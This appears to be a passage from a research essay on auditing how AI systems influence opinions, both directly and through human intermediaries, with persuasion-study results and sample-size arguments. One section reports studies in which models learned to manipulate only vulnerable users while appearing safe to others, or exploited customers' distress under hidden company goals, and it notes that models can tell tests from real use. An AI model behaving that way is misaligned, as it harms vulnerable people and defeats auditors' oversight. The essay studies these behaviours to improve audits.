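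Liu and colleagues tested groups of 24 agents that each held a different clue, with a confidently wrong agent in the most influential position. They set how widely each agent attended by choosing which messages it received. Accuracy was 0.64 higher with wide attention than with narrow attention. The experiment shows that agents who see only a few prominent sources copy those sources' mistakes, but it doesn't show how selectively language models use the messages they receive.

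In a separate test, agents started with noisy estimates of a number and kept some weight on them. Friedkin-Johnsen averaging with these adjusted weights predicted the groups' final estimates fairly well, accounting for 74 per cent of the variation. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the eight models in which Dhayalkar found updates that no average can produce. Both results can be true because a group's average can follow the linear prediction while individual agents deviate from it in opposite directions.

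### Tipping points in groups of language models

When agents gain from making the same choice, a small change in the number of committed agents can decide the outcome for everyone. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeatedly paired language models and had each pick a word. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last three rounds. Once the population had settled on a word, committed agents began using the same alternative word in every round. If there were enough of them, the rest switched too.

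The number of committed agents needed depended on the two words. Flint and colleagues calculated these thresholds with a model of large populations that they checked against simulations. In one case, a committed group of 3 per cent could switch a population of DeepSeek agents from one word to another, but switching it back took more than 63 per cent. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25 per cent. In the linear model, each additional persistent agent adds somewhat less influence than the one before, whereas here most additional agents have little effect until their number crosses the threshold and the population switches words.

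"Indirect" in the title refers to intermediate conventions, not intermediate agents. In one example with Qwen agents, a committed group had to make up 17 per cent of the population to replace one word with another directly. A group of 14 per cent succeeded by first briefly promoting a third word, which weakened the old convention. This staged approach can work even when every agent interacts with the committed group itself. Because any two agents in these populations could meet, the experiment cannot separate the influence of the committed agents from that of the agents they had already converted.

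## What an audit of direct interaction measures

A direct audit of the office chatbot would examine M1's conversations with it and test whether they changed M1's opinion of the four-day week. The auditor could also question the chatbot without involving anyone in the office. Developers, government institutes and academics already run both kinds of audit.

### Position, uptake and reach

An AI system's influence on a group depends on its position, uptake and reach. Its position is the opinion its output expresses, a number a between 0 and 1. Uptake is the direct weight w_iA that user i places on the system. Reach is the hitting probability h of people beyond its users. In the office, the position is 1, M1's uptake is 0.5, and the reach is 1/3 for M2 and 7/15 for T.

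An auditor who knows the position can estimate uptake from a conversation. If the person's opinion is x before it and x′ afterwards, then

x′ = x + w(a − x), which gives w = (x′ − x) / (a − x).

Suppose M1 starts at 0.4 and finishes at 0.7 after talking to a chatbot whose position is 1. M1 has closed half the gap, so w is 0.5. An estimate from one person is unreliable, because people often give slightly different answers when they rate the same statement twice. Experiments therefore take the average opinion of many people who discussed the topic with the chatbot and compare it to the average in a control group who did not. The difference between the two averages is w(a − x̄), where x̄ is the average starting opinion.

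Because this difference is a product, an audit cannot use it to measure position and uptake separately. A chatbot that agrees with its user produces no change, even if the user trusts it completely. A chatbot that the user ignores also produces no change.

A direct audit can estimate r in the equation h = (I − Q)⁻¹ r, but it cannot estimate Q, the weights people place on one another, from exchanges with the AI system.

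### Scoring what a model writes

Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, on work at the UK AI Security Institute, lists five kinds of test, roughly in order of cost. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model declines requests to influence someone. In automated evaluations, the model talks to a simulated user. In red teaming, experts try to provoke harmful behaviour. Usage monitoring analyses real chat logs after release, and randomised trials measure the effect on people. Refusal benchmarks and automated evaluations are the most common because developers can run them regularly, but they measure only the model's behaviour.

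In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They turned popular posts into opening questions, using four Reddit forums for marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. Language models played users with 15 styles of reply, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. Another model labelled the five models' responses using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

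When the models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 labelled responses contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the original posts. The models' figure is high partly because the list of techniques is broad. It includes logical appeal, which many people would want a chatbot to use. Logical appeal was the most common technique, appearing in 69 per cent of responses.

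This audit records how a model argues but not which side it favours. A response that gave logical arguments for and against a four-day week would count as persuasive even if its position were 0.5. To measure position, an auditor would also need to score the direction of each response, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with edited posts. The audit also does not measure whether responses change people's opinions, because no human took part in the conversations. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message containing a technique is not necessarily persuasive.

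### Test accounts on a live platform

On a platform that personalises its content, an auditor must find out what different users see. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 automated accounts on X for 24 days, starting with the US election of November 2024. GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 personas with a set age, background and political outlook. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every day, each account had eight sessions of about ten minutes, half on the algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the chronological "Following" feed.

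The accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views. The algorithmic feed contained a larger share of toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological one, but not a significantly larger share of left-leaning posts. Both left-leaning and right-leaning personas saw a larger share of right-leaning posts in the algorithmic feed, and right-leaning personas also saw fewer left-leaning posts. The algorithmic feed also draws on accounts the user does not follow, so the comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds, including the effect of the wider choice of posts.

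Some accounts had the same persona but showed X a different age, gender or location. These accounts followed the same rules of behaviour, so any consistent difference between their feeds must come from the platform's response to that signal. Averaged across personas, these signals made little difference, but they changed the feeds of particular personas in different directions.

The fixed personas make this comparison possible, but they also prevent the audit from measuring whether users adopt the views they read, because a test account's political outlook is fixed regardless of the posts it is shown. The audit also misses any change in the feed that would occur if a real user changed their mind and then clicked on different posts.

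### Randomised conversations with people

An audit needs human participants to measure uptake. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 people in the United States for their views on policy proposals before and after a chat with one of six models. The study covered 65 proposals in 12 topics, including tax, voting and the regulation of chatbots. A randomly chosen three quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic, and the rest talked to a chatbot about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade, so the results reflect ordinary use more closely than those of most persuasion experiments.

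Hewitt and colleagues asked whether the influence was desirable as well as how large it was. They compared the changes in support after the chats with those in four earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens had read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the same proposals in small groups. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic, not just using a chatbot, accounts for the match.

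Individual opinions moved by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of this is because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1, but this is weak evidence of an effect because the increase did not differ significantly from the change in the control group. If everyone had moved a tenth of the way towards a single position, the standard deviation would have fallen by 10%. The models may instead have told people what they wanted to hear, an explanation that Hewitt and colleagues suggest but did not test. In that case, the models have no single position, and an average over all users would understate their influence.

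Participants' ratings of the models were a poor guide to influence. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, such as how compelling and enjoyable its responses were, but the six models did not differ reliably in how much they changed people's views.

A larger study at Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In two groups, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one of them, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. The control group read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or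 giving up part of their payment for a cause.

On public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions asked for one, compared with 8.8 per cent when the instructions gave only the goal. With either set of instructions, conversation changed more opinions than the cards did, but asking for manipulation had no significant extra effect. An audit that counted manipulative responses would have scored the two versions of the model very differently, although they had about the same influence on policy opinions.

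The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The cards were persuasive too, so that version's uptake may still have been positive. Results in India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an audit's findings in one country may not apply in another.

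Ratings before and after a conversation can also mislead. In earlier experiments on conspiracy beliefs, participants explained their evidence for a belief and then immediately rated a summary of the belief, which often included that evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes two problems with this design. Explaining a belief may temporarily affect the first rating, and a lower second rating may mean only that someone has dropped one piece of evidence while still holding the belief. A control group that gives the same explanation solves the first problem but not the second. The paper's new experiments therefore vary when participants rate the belief and how specific the summary is.

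### The size of direct effects

The largest experiments measure how persuasive a model can be when instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. In conversations that averaged nine minutes, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement with its assigned position by 11.8 points out of 100, compared with the control group. GPT-4.5 raised it by 10.5 points and Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

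*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's newest large study, compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with a person or an AI system, without being told which. The table shows how much each persuader raised agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

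| Persuader | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| AI systems | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |

If participants started at 50 on average and the AI system's position was 100, its 13.9-point effect would correspond to an uptake of 0.28. That is well below M1's 0.5, but it comes from a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who initially disagreed with the policy. This fits the linear model, in which a wider gap produces a larger shift, although people who already agree also have less room to move on the scale. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found shifts even when the model had neutral instructions and was not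 told to persuade. The effect was again stronger among people who initially disagreed with the model.

The AI systems' advantage came largely from how much information they supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited one group of AI systems to human speed and message length, those systems made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Uptake from a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to the weight T gives M1 at lunch, where M1 talks at human speed. M1 is also T's friend, whereas everybody in the experiment talked to strangers.

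Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who had compared AI systems with experts contacted their participants again, and 2,782 from the attitude experiments responded, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If 60 per cent of an effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 14 per cent of the AI systems' effect remained. This suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and issues.

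Real users may talk to a chatbot every week. Suppose each conversation closes a fifth of the gap between the user's opinion and the chatbot's, and 60 per cent of any shift fades every four weeks. A person who starts at 0 and talks once to a chatbot at 1 moves to 0.2, then falls back to 0.08 after four weeks. If they talked to it every week, their opinion would eventually be about 0.55 after each conversation. This assumes that every conversation closes the same fraction of the gap, which the single-conversation experiments cannot test. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on repeated use from 770 people, who each had four weekly conversations with one of four models.

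Attitudes are also an incomplete measure of influence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask UK adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If M1 already favoured the four-day week, a chatbot could prompt M1 to campaign for it at lunch without changing M1's opinion, and an attitude survey would record no uptake.

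All these figures come from paid participants. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports the researchers' caution that long, information-heavy conversations may be hard to achieve in real life. An experiment measures uptake among people who have the conversation, so estimating uptake across the whole population also requires knowing what share of people would have one.

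### Where the measurements stop

The table shows whose opinions each audit recorded and when it last recorded them.

| Audit | Whose opinions | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations, Poungpeth and colleagues | Nobody's | None |
| Test accounts on X, Morosini and colleagues | Nobody's | None |
| Policy discussions, Hewitt and colleagues | Participants' | Right after the chat |
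| Harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues | Participants' | Same session |
| Petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues | Participants' | Same session |
| Comparison of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues | Participants' | One month later, in one experiment |
| Comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues | Participants' | Five to ten months later |

None of these audits followed anyone the participants later spoke to. If M1 had taken part, researchers would have had M1's answers but none from M2 or T. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on interactions between one person and one model only partly addresses concerns about the manipulation of groups or society.

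An audit with a longer follow-up still records the same person's opinion, but other people have had more time to influence it. Right after the conversation, the difference between M1 and the control group is mostly due to the chatbot. Ten months later, M1 has had many lunches with colleagues who never took part, so the remaining difference reflects both how much of the initial change M1 has retained and how far those colleagues have pulled M1 back.

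### What direct audits do well

Researchers who only observe M1 agreeing with the chatbot cannot easily tell whether the chatbot influenced M1 or both drew on the same think-tank report. Random assignment solves this problem because people who have read the report are about equally common in the treatment and control groups, so the report cannot explain a difference between the groups. Random assignment can also show which feature of a system matters, as it did when researchers slowed the AI systems down to human speed.

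The auditor can also tell which system is responsible for a change in opinion, because they know which model and instructions each participant received. They can compare versions of a model too. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. A developer would therefore need to repeat the audit after an update, even one that keeps the same underlying model.

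A direct audit can also take place before a system has any users. Google DeepMind used its manipulation experiments for the safety information it published with Gemini 3 Pro. If nobody places any weight on a system, r is zero, and so is h for everyone. A developer who found and removed a harmful bias before release would therefore protect T as well as M1. Low but positive uptake gives less assurance, because users who rely heavily on one another can still have a high h.

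Early warning depends on the model behaving in the test as it would after release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A conversation with a human participant probably resembles real use more closely than one with a simulated user. But in many of these experiments, researchers instruct the model to persuade people of an assigned position, and that instruction could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

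## Can a direct audit detect routed influence?

An auditor who examines only T's own exchanges with the chatbot cannot detect the chatbot's influence on her, because she has no such exchanges. The linear model allows a proof of this and shows which assumptions the proof needs. Some of those assumptions fail in practice, and a well-designed audit can exploit those failures.

### Two networks with the same audit data

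We can compare the office with a second office in which M1 has never used the chatbot and gives that half of their weight to the news source instead. Everything else is the same, including the chatbot's opinion of 1.

| | Office | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| M1's weight on the AI system | 0.5 | 0 |
| M1's weight on the news source | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| T's exchanges with the AI system | None | None |
| T's final opinion | 0.467 | 0 |

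The record of T's exchanges is empty in both networks, so any rule the auditor applies to it gives the same answer in both or, if the rule involves chance, the same probability of each answer. An audit that wrongly reports influence in 5 per cent of offices like the twin will therefore report it in only 5 per cent of offices like the original.

Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, state the general rule. When a test has to tell two situations P and Q apart, the smallest possible sum of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate is

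1 − TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of results. It is zero for two identical records, so the error rates sum to at least 1, and a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate misses at least 95 per cent of real cases. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines when auditors can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. Here they cannot, because additional empty records give them no new information.

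Most audits examine somebody, even if they do not examine T. The argument for those audits has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The audit leaves out the intermediaries.
2. The AI system behaves differently towards intermediaries, so its exchanges with other people do not show what it tells them.
3. The intermediaries are users of the AI system.
4. The audit's data are therefore equally likely whether or not the influence reaches T.
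5. So no test of those data detects the influence more often than it raises a false alarm.

Premise 1 is enough to reach the conclusion for the office and its twin. Users elsewhere have the same conversations in both cases, since only M1's weights differ. Premise 2 adds that the auditor does not even learn the chatbot's position. Premise 3 favours the auditor, because it means the influence starts in a conversation that a direct audit could have examined.

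The conclusion does not depend on linear averaging, which only determines the figure of 0.467. If everyone in the office instead adopted a view once the sources holding it carried half of their weight, T would end at 1 and the audit data would still be the same as in the twin.

A randomised experiment on T would not detect the routed influence either. Suppose she and others like her talk to the chatbot, and each closes 28 per cent of the gap between their opinion and its position. T moves by 0.15 from a starting opinion of 0.467 in the office, and by 0.28 from 0 in the twin. When the auditor divides each shift by the initial gap, she finds the same uptake, 0.28, in both. People in the control group also eat lunch with colleagues who use the chatbot, so comparing the two groups cancels out the routed influence. T's starting opinion differs between the networks, but it does not show where her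 view came from, because different networks can produce the same opinion.

### Premise 1: the audit leaves out the intermediaries

An auditor who examines M1 can easily tell the two networks apart. In the office, M1 talks to the chatbot and moves from 0 to 0.5, but in the twin M1 does not talk to it. Such an audit detects the first hop of the influence on T.

The audit still misses the second hop. In another twin, M1 uses the chatbot as before, but T ignores her colleagues and gets all her views from the news. M1's first conversation has the same effect, yet T's final opinion is 0. An auditor who followed M1 until opinions settled would find M1 at 0.57 instead of 0.60, because T no longer passes anything back through M2. Few surveys could measure such a small difference, and many other things could cause it.

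The model reduces each exchange to an opinion, but real conversations can contain more clues. If M1 asks the chatbot to draft a message to T about the four-day week, the log contains the draft and T's name. The auditor can then see where the influence might go, but not whether M1 sent the message or T gave it any weight.

Evidence on what users pass on to others is limited. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, gave 120 people a mixture of manipulative and neutral AI replies, then showed them anonymised accounts of other participants' decisions. They report an average influence between participants of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this figure comes from the weights of a model they fitted to the responses, and every participant had also seen the AI replies. The study therefore cannot separate participants' influence on one another from the AI system's direct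 influence on them.

An auditor who wants to include intermediaries has to find them first. Tsirtsis and colleagues name some likely groups, including journalists, politicians, doctors and lawyers, who increasingly use AI systems to research and draft text that other people rely on. Recruiting from these professions would help the auditor find people whose influence spreads through published work or professional advice, but it would miss M1, who is influential only at one lunch table.

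### Premise 2: the AI system treats intermediaries differently

If the chatbot tells everyone the same thing, the auditor does not need to find M1, because any conversation, including the auditor's own, reveals that the chatbot's position is 1. But its position is also 1 in the twin, where it influences nobody, so the auditor cannot infer anything about its reach from its position.

The system's position does set an upper limit on its influence. A hitting probability cannot exceed 1, so changing the system's position by 0.02 cannot change anyone's final opinion by more than 0.02, directly or through others. An auditor who finds that a chatbot is within 0.02 of a balanced position can rule out a large effect from the remaining bias without knowing anything about the network. For a chatbot at 1, the limit is too loose to be useful. For an AI system that edits messages, the auditor needs to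 measure its neutral point, because the bias in a single edit can build up over a conversation. The opinion the model states can also point the wrong way, as it did on atheism.

There is good evidence that language models can learn to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users treated the model as a therapist and told it about harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs. Users whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging these desires. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

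An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations with such a model would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so general-purpose tests were not a reliable alternative. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the models did better on safety tests, but their harmful behaviour fell only a little.

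Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found a related pattern in newer models that had no special training. They tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other option in instructions the customer could not see. Before receiving these instructions, one model recommended a $420 refund over a $150 travel voucher in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take it.

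Jiang and colleagues paired each message that disclosed a difficulty with one that stated the opposite, such as that money was not an issue, to check whether a model was exploiting the difficulty itself. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles to promote the company's option. In the nine open models, the hidden goal raised the share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more among customers who were short of money than among those who were not. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies, so such behaviour is not inevitable.

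Even with the right conversation, an auditor may be able to see what an assistant did to a customer without knowing whether the company asked for it. Given both the customer's message and the reply, the best of Jiang and colleagues' classifiers could tell exploitative sales talk from other sales talk with 83 per cent accuracy. It was harder to tell whether a company's instruction was behind the sales talk when the assistant had also been told to hide its goal. In that case, the classifiers scored 53 on models they had not seen in training, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training them on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the score to 84.

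Neither experiment involved intermediaries, and vulnerable users are not necessarily influential. But the experiments do show that a model can change its behaviour in response to a cue in the conversation, and a user's occupation or audience could be such a cue. An auditor could test this with matched messages, for example by asking about the four-day week twice, once as someone writing a newspaper column and once as someone who is just curious. This method only covers cues the auditor thinks of. When Jiang and colleagues left one type of vulnerability out of a classifier's training, it scored 73 on that type, compared with 84 for a classifier trained on the same number of replies covering all four types.

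A system may also adapt to a user's history, which a short test message cannot reproduce. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues for this reason that auditors should study real interactions instead of simulated ones. In the office, such an audit would show what the chatbot tells M1 after months of use, but it still would not show how M1 then influences others.

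### Premise 3: the intermediaries are users

A software-generated web page could replace M1, taking half of its position on the four-day week from the chatbot, a fifth from the news source and the rest from M2's posts. If T and M2 give the page the weight they used to give M1, T's final opinion is again 0.467, but nobody in the office uses the chatbot any more. An auditor who examined every person there would find no direct weight on the chatbot, set r to zero, and calculate from h = (I − Q)⁻¹ r that it influences nobody. The formula is correct, but the auditor has left out the page, which needs its own row in the table of weights.

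A second AI system can also be an intermediary, for instance if its developers train it on the chatbot's output or if it queries the chatbot while running. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that auditors can miss such effects when they examine components separately, or when they examine a whole application without tracing how its components interact. Some components become active only under certain conditions, and companies that build on a model may add others that its auditors never see.

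An auditor can still learn the system's position through an ordinary conversation if the page or second system receives the same answers as everybody else. But if a company connects to the chatbot through a programming interface and gives it separate instructions, an auditor who tests only the public chat window may learn the wrong position.

A platform that learns from its users is even harder to include. Retraining increases its influence on people who ignore it, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, a standard network model that treats the platform as unchanging gives only a lower bound on that influence. An auditor who left out retraining would underestimate the influence even if they knew how much weight everyone gave to everyone else.

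### The chance of sampling an intermediary

Suppose an AI system has 100,000 users, 50 of whom are intermediaries that it treats differently. An auditor who does not know who they are examines 1,000 users at random. If d is the share of intermediaries and n the sample size, the chance of including at least one is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

So about three audits in five leave out the intermediaries by chance. The auditor would need to examine about 6,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

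Researchers use the same formula to look for rare infections. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applies it to 1,248 animal samples from Thailand. If 0.5 per cent of the animals had carried the virus, the samples would almost certainly have included an infected one. The intermediaries are only a tenth as common. The study also uses the rule of three: if a sample of n contains no cases, the true share could be as high as 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. An auditor who finds nothing unusual among 1,000 users therefore cannot rule out that the system treats 300 of the 100,000 users differently.

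These figures assume a perfect test. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how veterinary authorities allow for imperfect tests when they try to show that cattle are free of a disease. The authorities choose the lowest level of infection they want to detect and calculate how likely their tests are to miss it. Similarly, an auditor whose test misses a fifth of intermediaries has a 33 per cent chance of finding one, compared with 39 per cent for a perfect test. A fifth is realistic, because Jiang and colleagues' classifiers missed between 15 and 29 per cent of the open models' exploitative replies to vulnerable customers.

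False alarms may be a bigger problem. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary users, a sample of 1,000 will produce about ten false alarms but contain an average of only 0.5 intermediaries. Veterinary authorities investigate positive results until they can confirm or dismiss them. They also begin testing with the animals most likely to carry the infection. An auditor would similarly begin with the users most likely to be intermediaries.

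### How many people an experiment needs

An auditor who measures opinions has a further problem, because people's answers vary for many reasons. *Statistical primer* gives the usual formula for the number of people needed in each arm of an experiment:

n = 2σ² (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / Δ².

Here Δ is the difference between the average opinions of the two arms, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The z-values are 1.960 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 0.842 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power).

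Suppose conversation with the AI system shifts each of the 50 intermediaries by 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and has no effect on anyone else, and that σ is 25. The average shift across all users is 50 × 20 / 100,000 = 0.01 points, so

n = 2 × 25² × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.01² ≈ 98 million.

That is almost a thousand times the number of users. If the auditor enrolled all 100,000 users, with half in each arm, the experiment would detect the effect 5.04 per cent of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

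If the auditor enrols only intermediaries, Δ is 20 and the formula gives about 25 people per arm, which would use all 50 intermediaries. The formula is approximate, and the t-test that researchers normally use for small groups needs 26 per arm, or 52 intermediaries, two more than there are. The table covers cases where the auditor can identify intermediaries only roughly, so the sample also includes other users.

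| Share of intermediaries in the sample | Average shift (points) | People per arm | Intermediaries needed in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | About 2,450 | About 490 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | About 245,000 | About 4,900 |
| 1 in 2,000 (random sample) | 0.01 | About 98 million | About 98,000 |

Adding ordinary users to the sample weakens the experiment because it raises the number of intermediaries needed. A sample with only 50 intermediaries has too few, even if they make up half of it.

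Comparing averages may be a poor way to detect large changes in a few people. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) study a test better suited to rare effects, such as covert radio signals on a few unknown frequencies. The test counts how many results exceed each of many cut-offs and compares those counts with what chance would produce. In large samples, it detects the signals whenever the best possible test would, but no test can detect signals that are too weak and rare.

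Detection depends on the share of people affected, written as n^(−β), and the size of their shift, written as √(2r log n) standard deviations, where n is now the total number of people observed. When β is between 1/2 and 3/4, r must be above β − 1/2 for detection to be possible. For 50 people in 100,000 who shift by 20 points, β is 0.66 and r is 0.03, far below the required 0.16. They would have to shift by about 48 points to reach this boundary. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) states that below the boundary, the power of any test falls to its false-alarm rate as the sample grows, which leaves the auditor in almost the same position as with the office and its twin.

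The boundary is exact only for very large samples, but Cai and Wu's inequalities give a limit for this case too. If users' answers follow a normal distribution, no test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can have more than about 12.5 per cent power, even with data on all 100,000 users and perfect knowledge of how their answers would otherwise vary. An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by scoring the system's answers instead of people's opinions. Once the auditor has found a cue that changes the system's behaviour, they can send the system the same message hundreds of times without recruiting anyone.

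### A tiny nudge to everyone

Tsirtsis and colleagues ask what happens if a model nudges millions of users slightly in the same direction. Suppose the AI system shifts each of its 100,000 users by a tenth of a point. The shifts add up to 10,000 points, compared with 1,000 when it shifts 50 intermediaries by 20 points each. But no single user's change stands out, and an experiment would need about 980,000 people per arm to detect a shift this small. An experiment that enrolled every user would have only about 10 per cent power.

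Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 1 per cent of studies in that field had 80 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which in this example would be 5 points, or fifty times the nudge. The 2025 comparison of 19 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 participants. An experiment of that size with two equal arms could reliably detect a shift of about half a point.

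The nudge is easier to detect in what the system writes. It is the same for everyone, so premise 2 fails and the auditor can use any conversation. If users give the system a tenth of their weight, a 0.1-point shift in their opinions corresponds to a 1-point shift in its position. Suppose the scores of individual answers also have a standard deviation of 25. Detecting that 1-point shift between two versions of the system then takes about 9,800 answers from each, which software can generate and score. The auditor would still have to estimate separately how much weight users give the system.

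People outside the audit also affect which case has the larger total effect. Suppose each of the 50 intermediaries has 1,000 readers who place half of their weight on that intermediary. The readers shift by 10 points each, or 500,000 points in total. If each of the 100,000 nudged users has two friends who place half of their weight on that user, the friends add only 10,000 points. The nudge has ten times the effect of the targeted influence among users, but much less once readers and friends are included, so an auditor who examined only users would rank the two cases in the wrong order.

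European law may not require anyone to look for such a nudge. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess systemic risks and undergo independent audits. Tsirtsis and colleagues think it is unclear whether judges would count biased edits to users' posts as a systemic risk. They also think it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act requires developers to test whether their models push texts on contested topics in one direction.

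The table shows when a direct audit detects the influence at its first hop, when it reveals only the system's position, and when it misses the influence.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The auditor enrols the intermediaries themselves and compares them with a control group | Detected, as far as the intermediaries |
| The auditor examines other users, and the system tells everyone the same thing | Position only |
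| The auditor poses as an intermediary and uses a cue that the system responds to | Position only |
| The auditor examines other users, and the system treats intermediaries differently | Missed |
| The auditor samples 1,000 of 100,000 users at random, and the system treats 50 differently | Usually missed |
| A web page or second AI system passes on the same answers that users receive | Position only |
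| A web page or second AI system receives different answers, which the auditor does not test | Missed |
| The system nudges everyone slightly, and the auditor compares users' opinions | Usually missed |
| The system nudges everyone slightly, and the auditor scores thousands of its answers | Position only |

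## Inferring the route from observed opinions

An auditor could survey everyone in the office, instead of studying conversations with the chatbot, and try to work out from people's opinions who influenced whom. In the linear model, the auditor can work out the route from opinions recorded at every step. If the opinions are recorded only after everyone has settled, the auditor also needs to know something about who hears whom.

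### Two networks with the same final opinions

Suppose T stops listening to her colleagues and gives 7/15 of her weight to the AI system and 8/15 to the news source. The other rows of the table stay the same, so M2 still listens to T.

| T's weights on | A | N | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed network | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direct network | 7/15 | 8/15 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI system's opinion is a and the news source's is b, T settles at 7a/15 + 8b/15 in both networks. M2 therefore hears the same final opinion from T in both, and M1 and M2 also each settle at the same opinion in both. This holds for any a and b, so surveying final opinions, even on a hundred topics, would not distinguish the network where the AI system's influence on T is entirely routed from the one where it is entirely direct.

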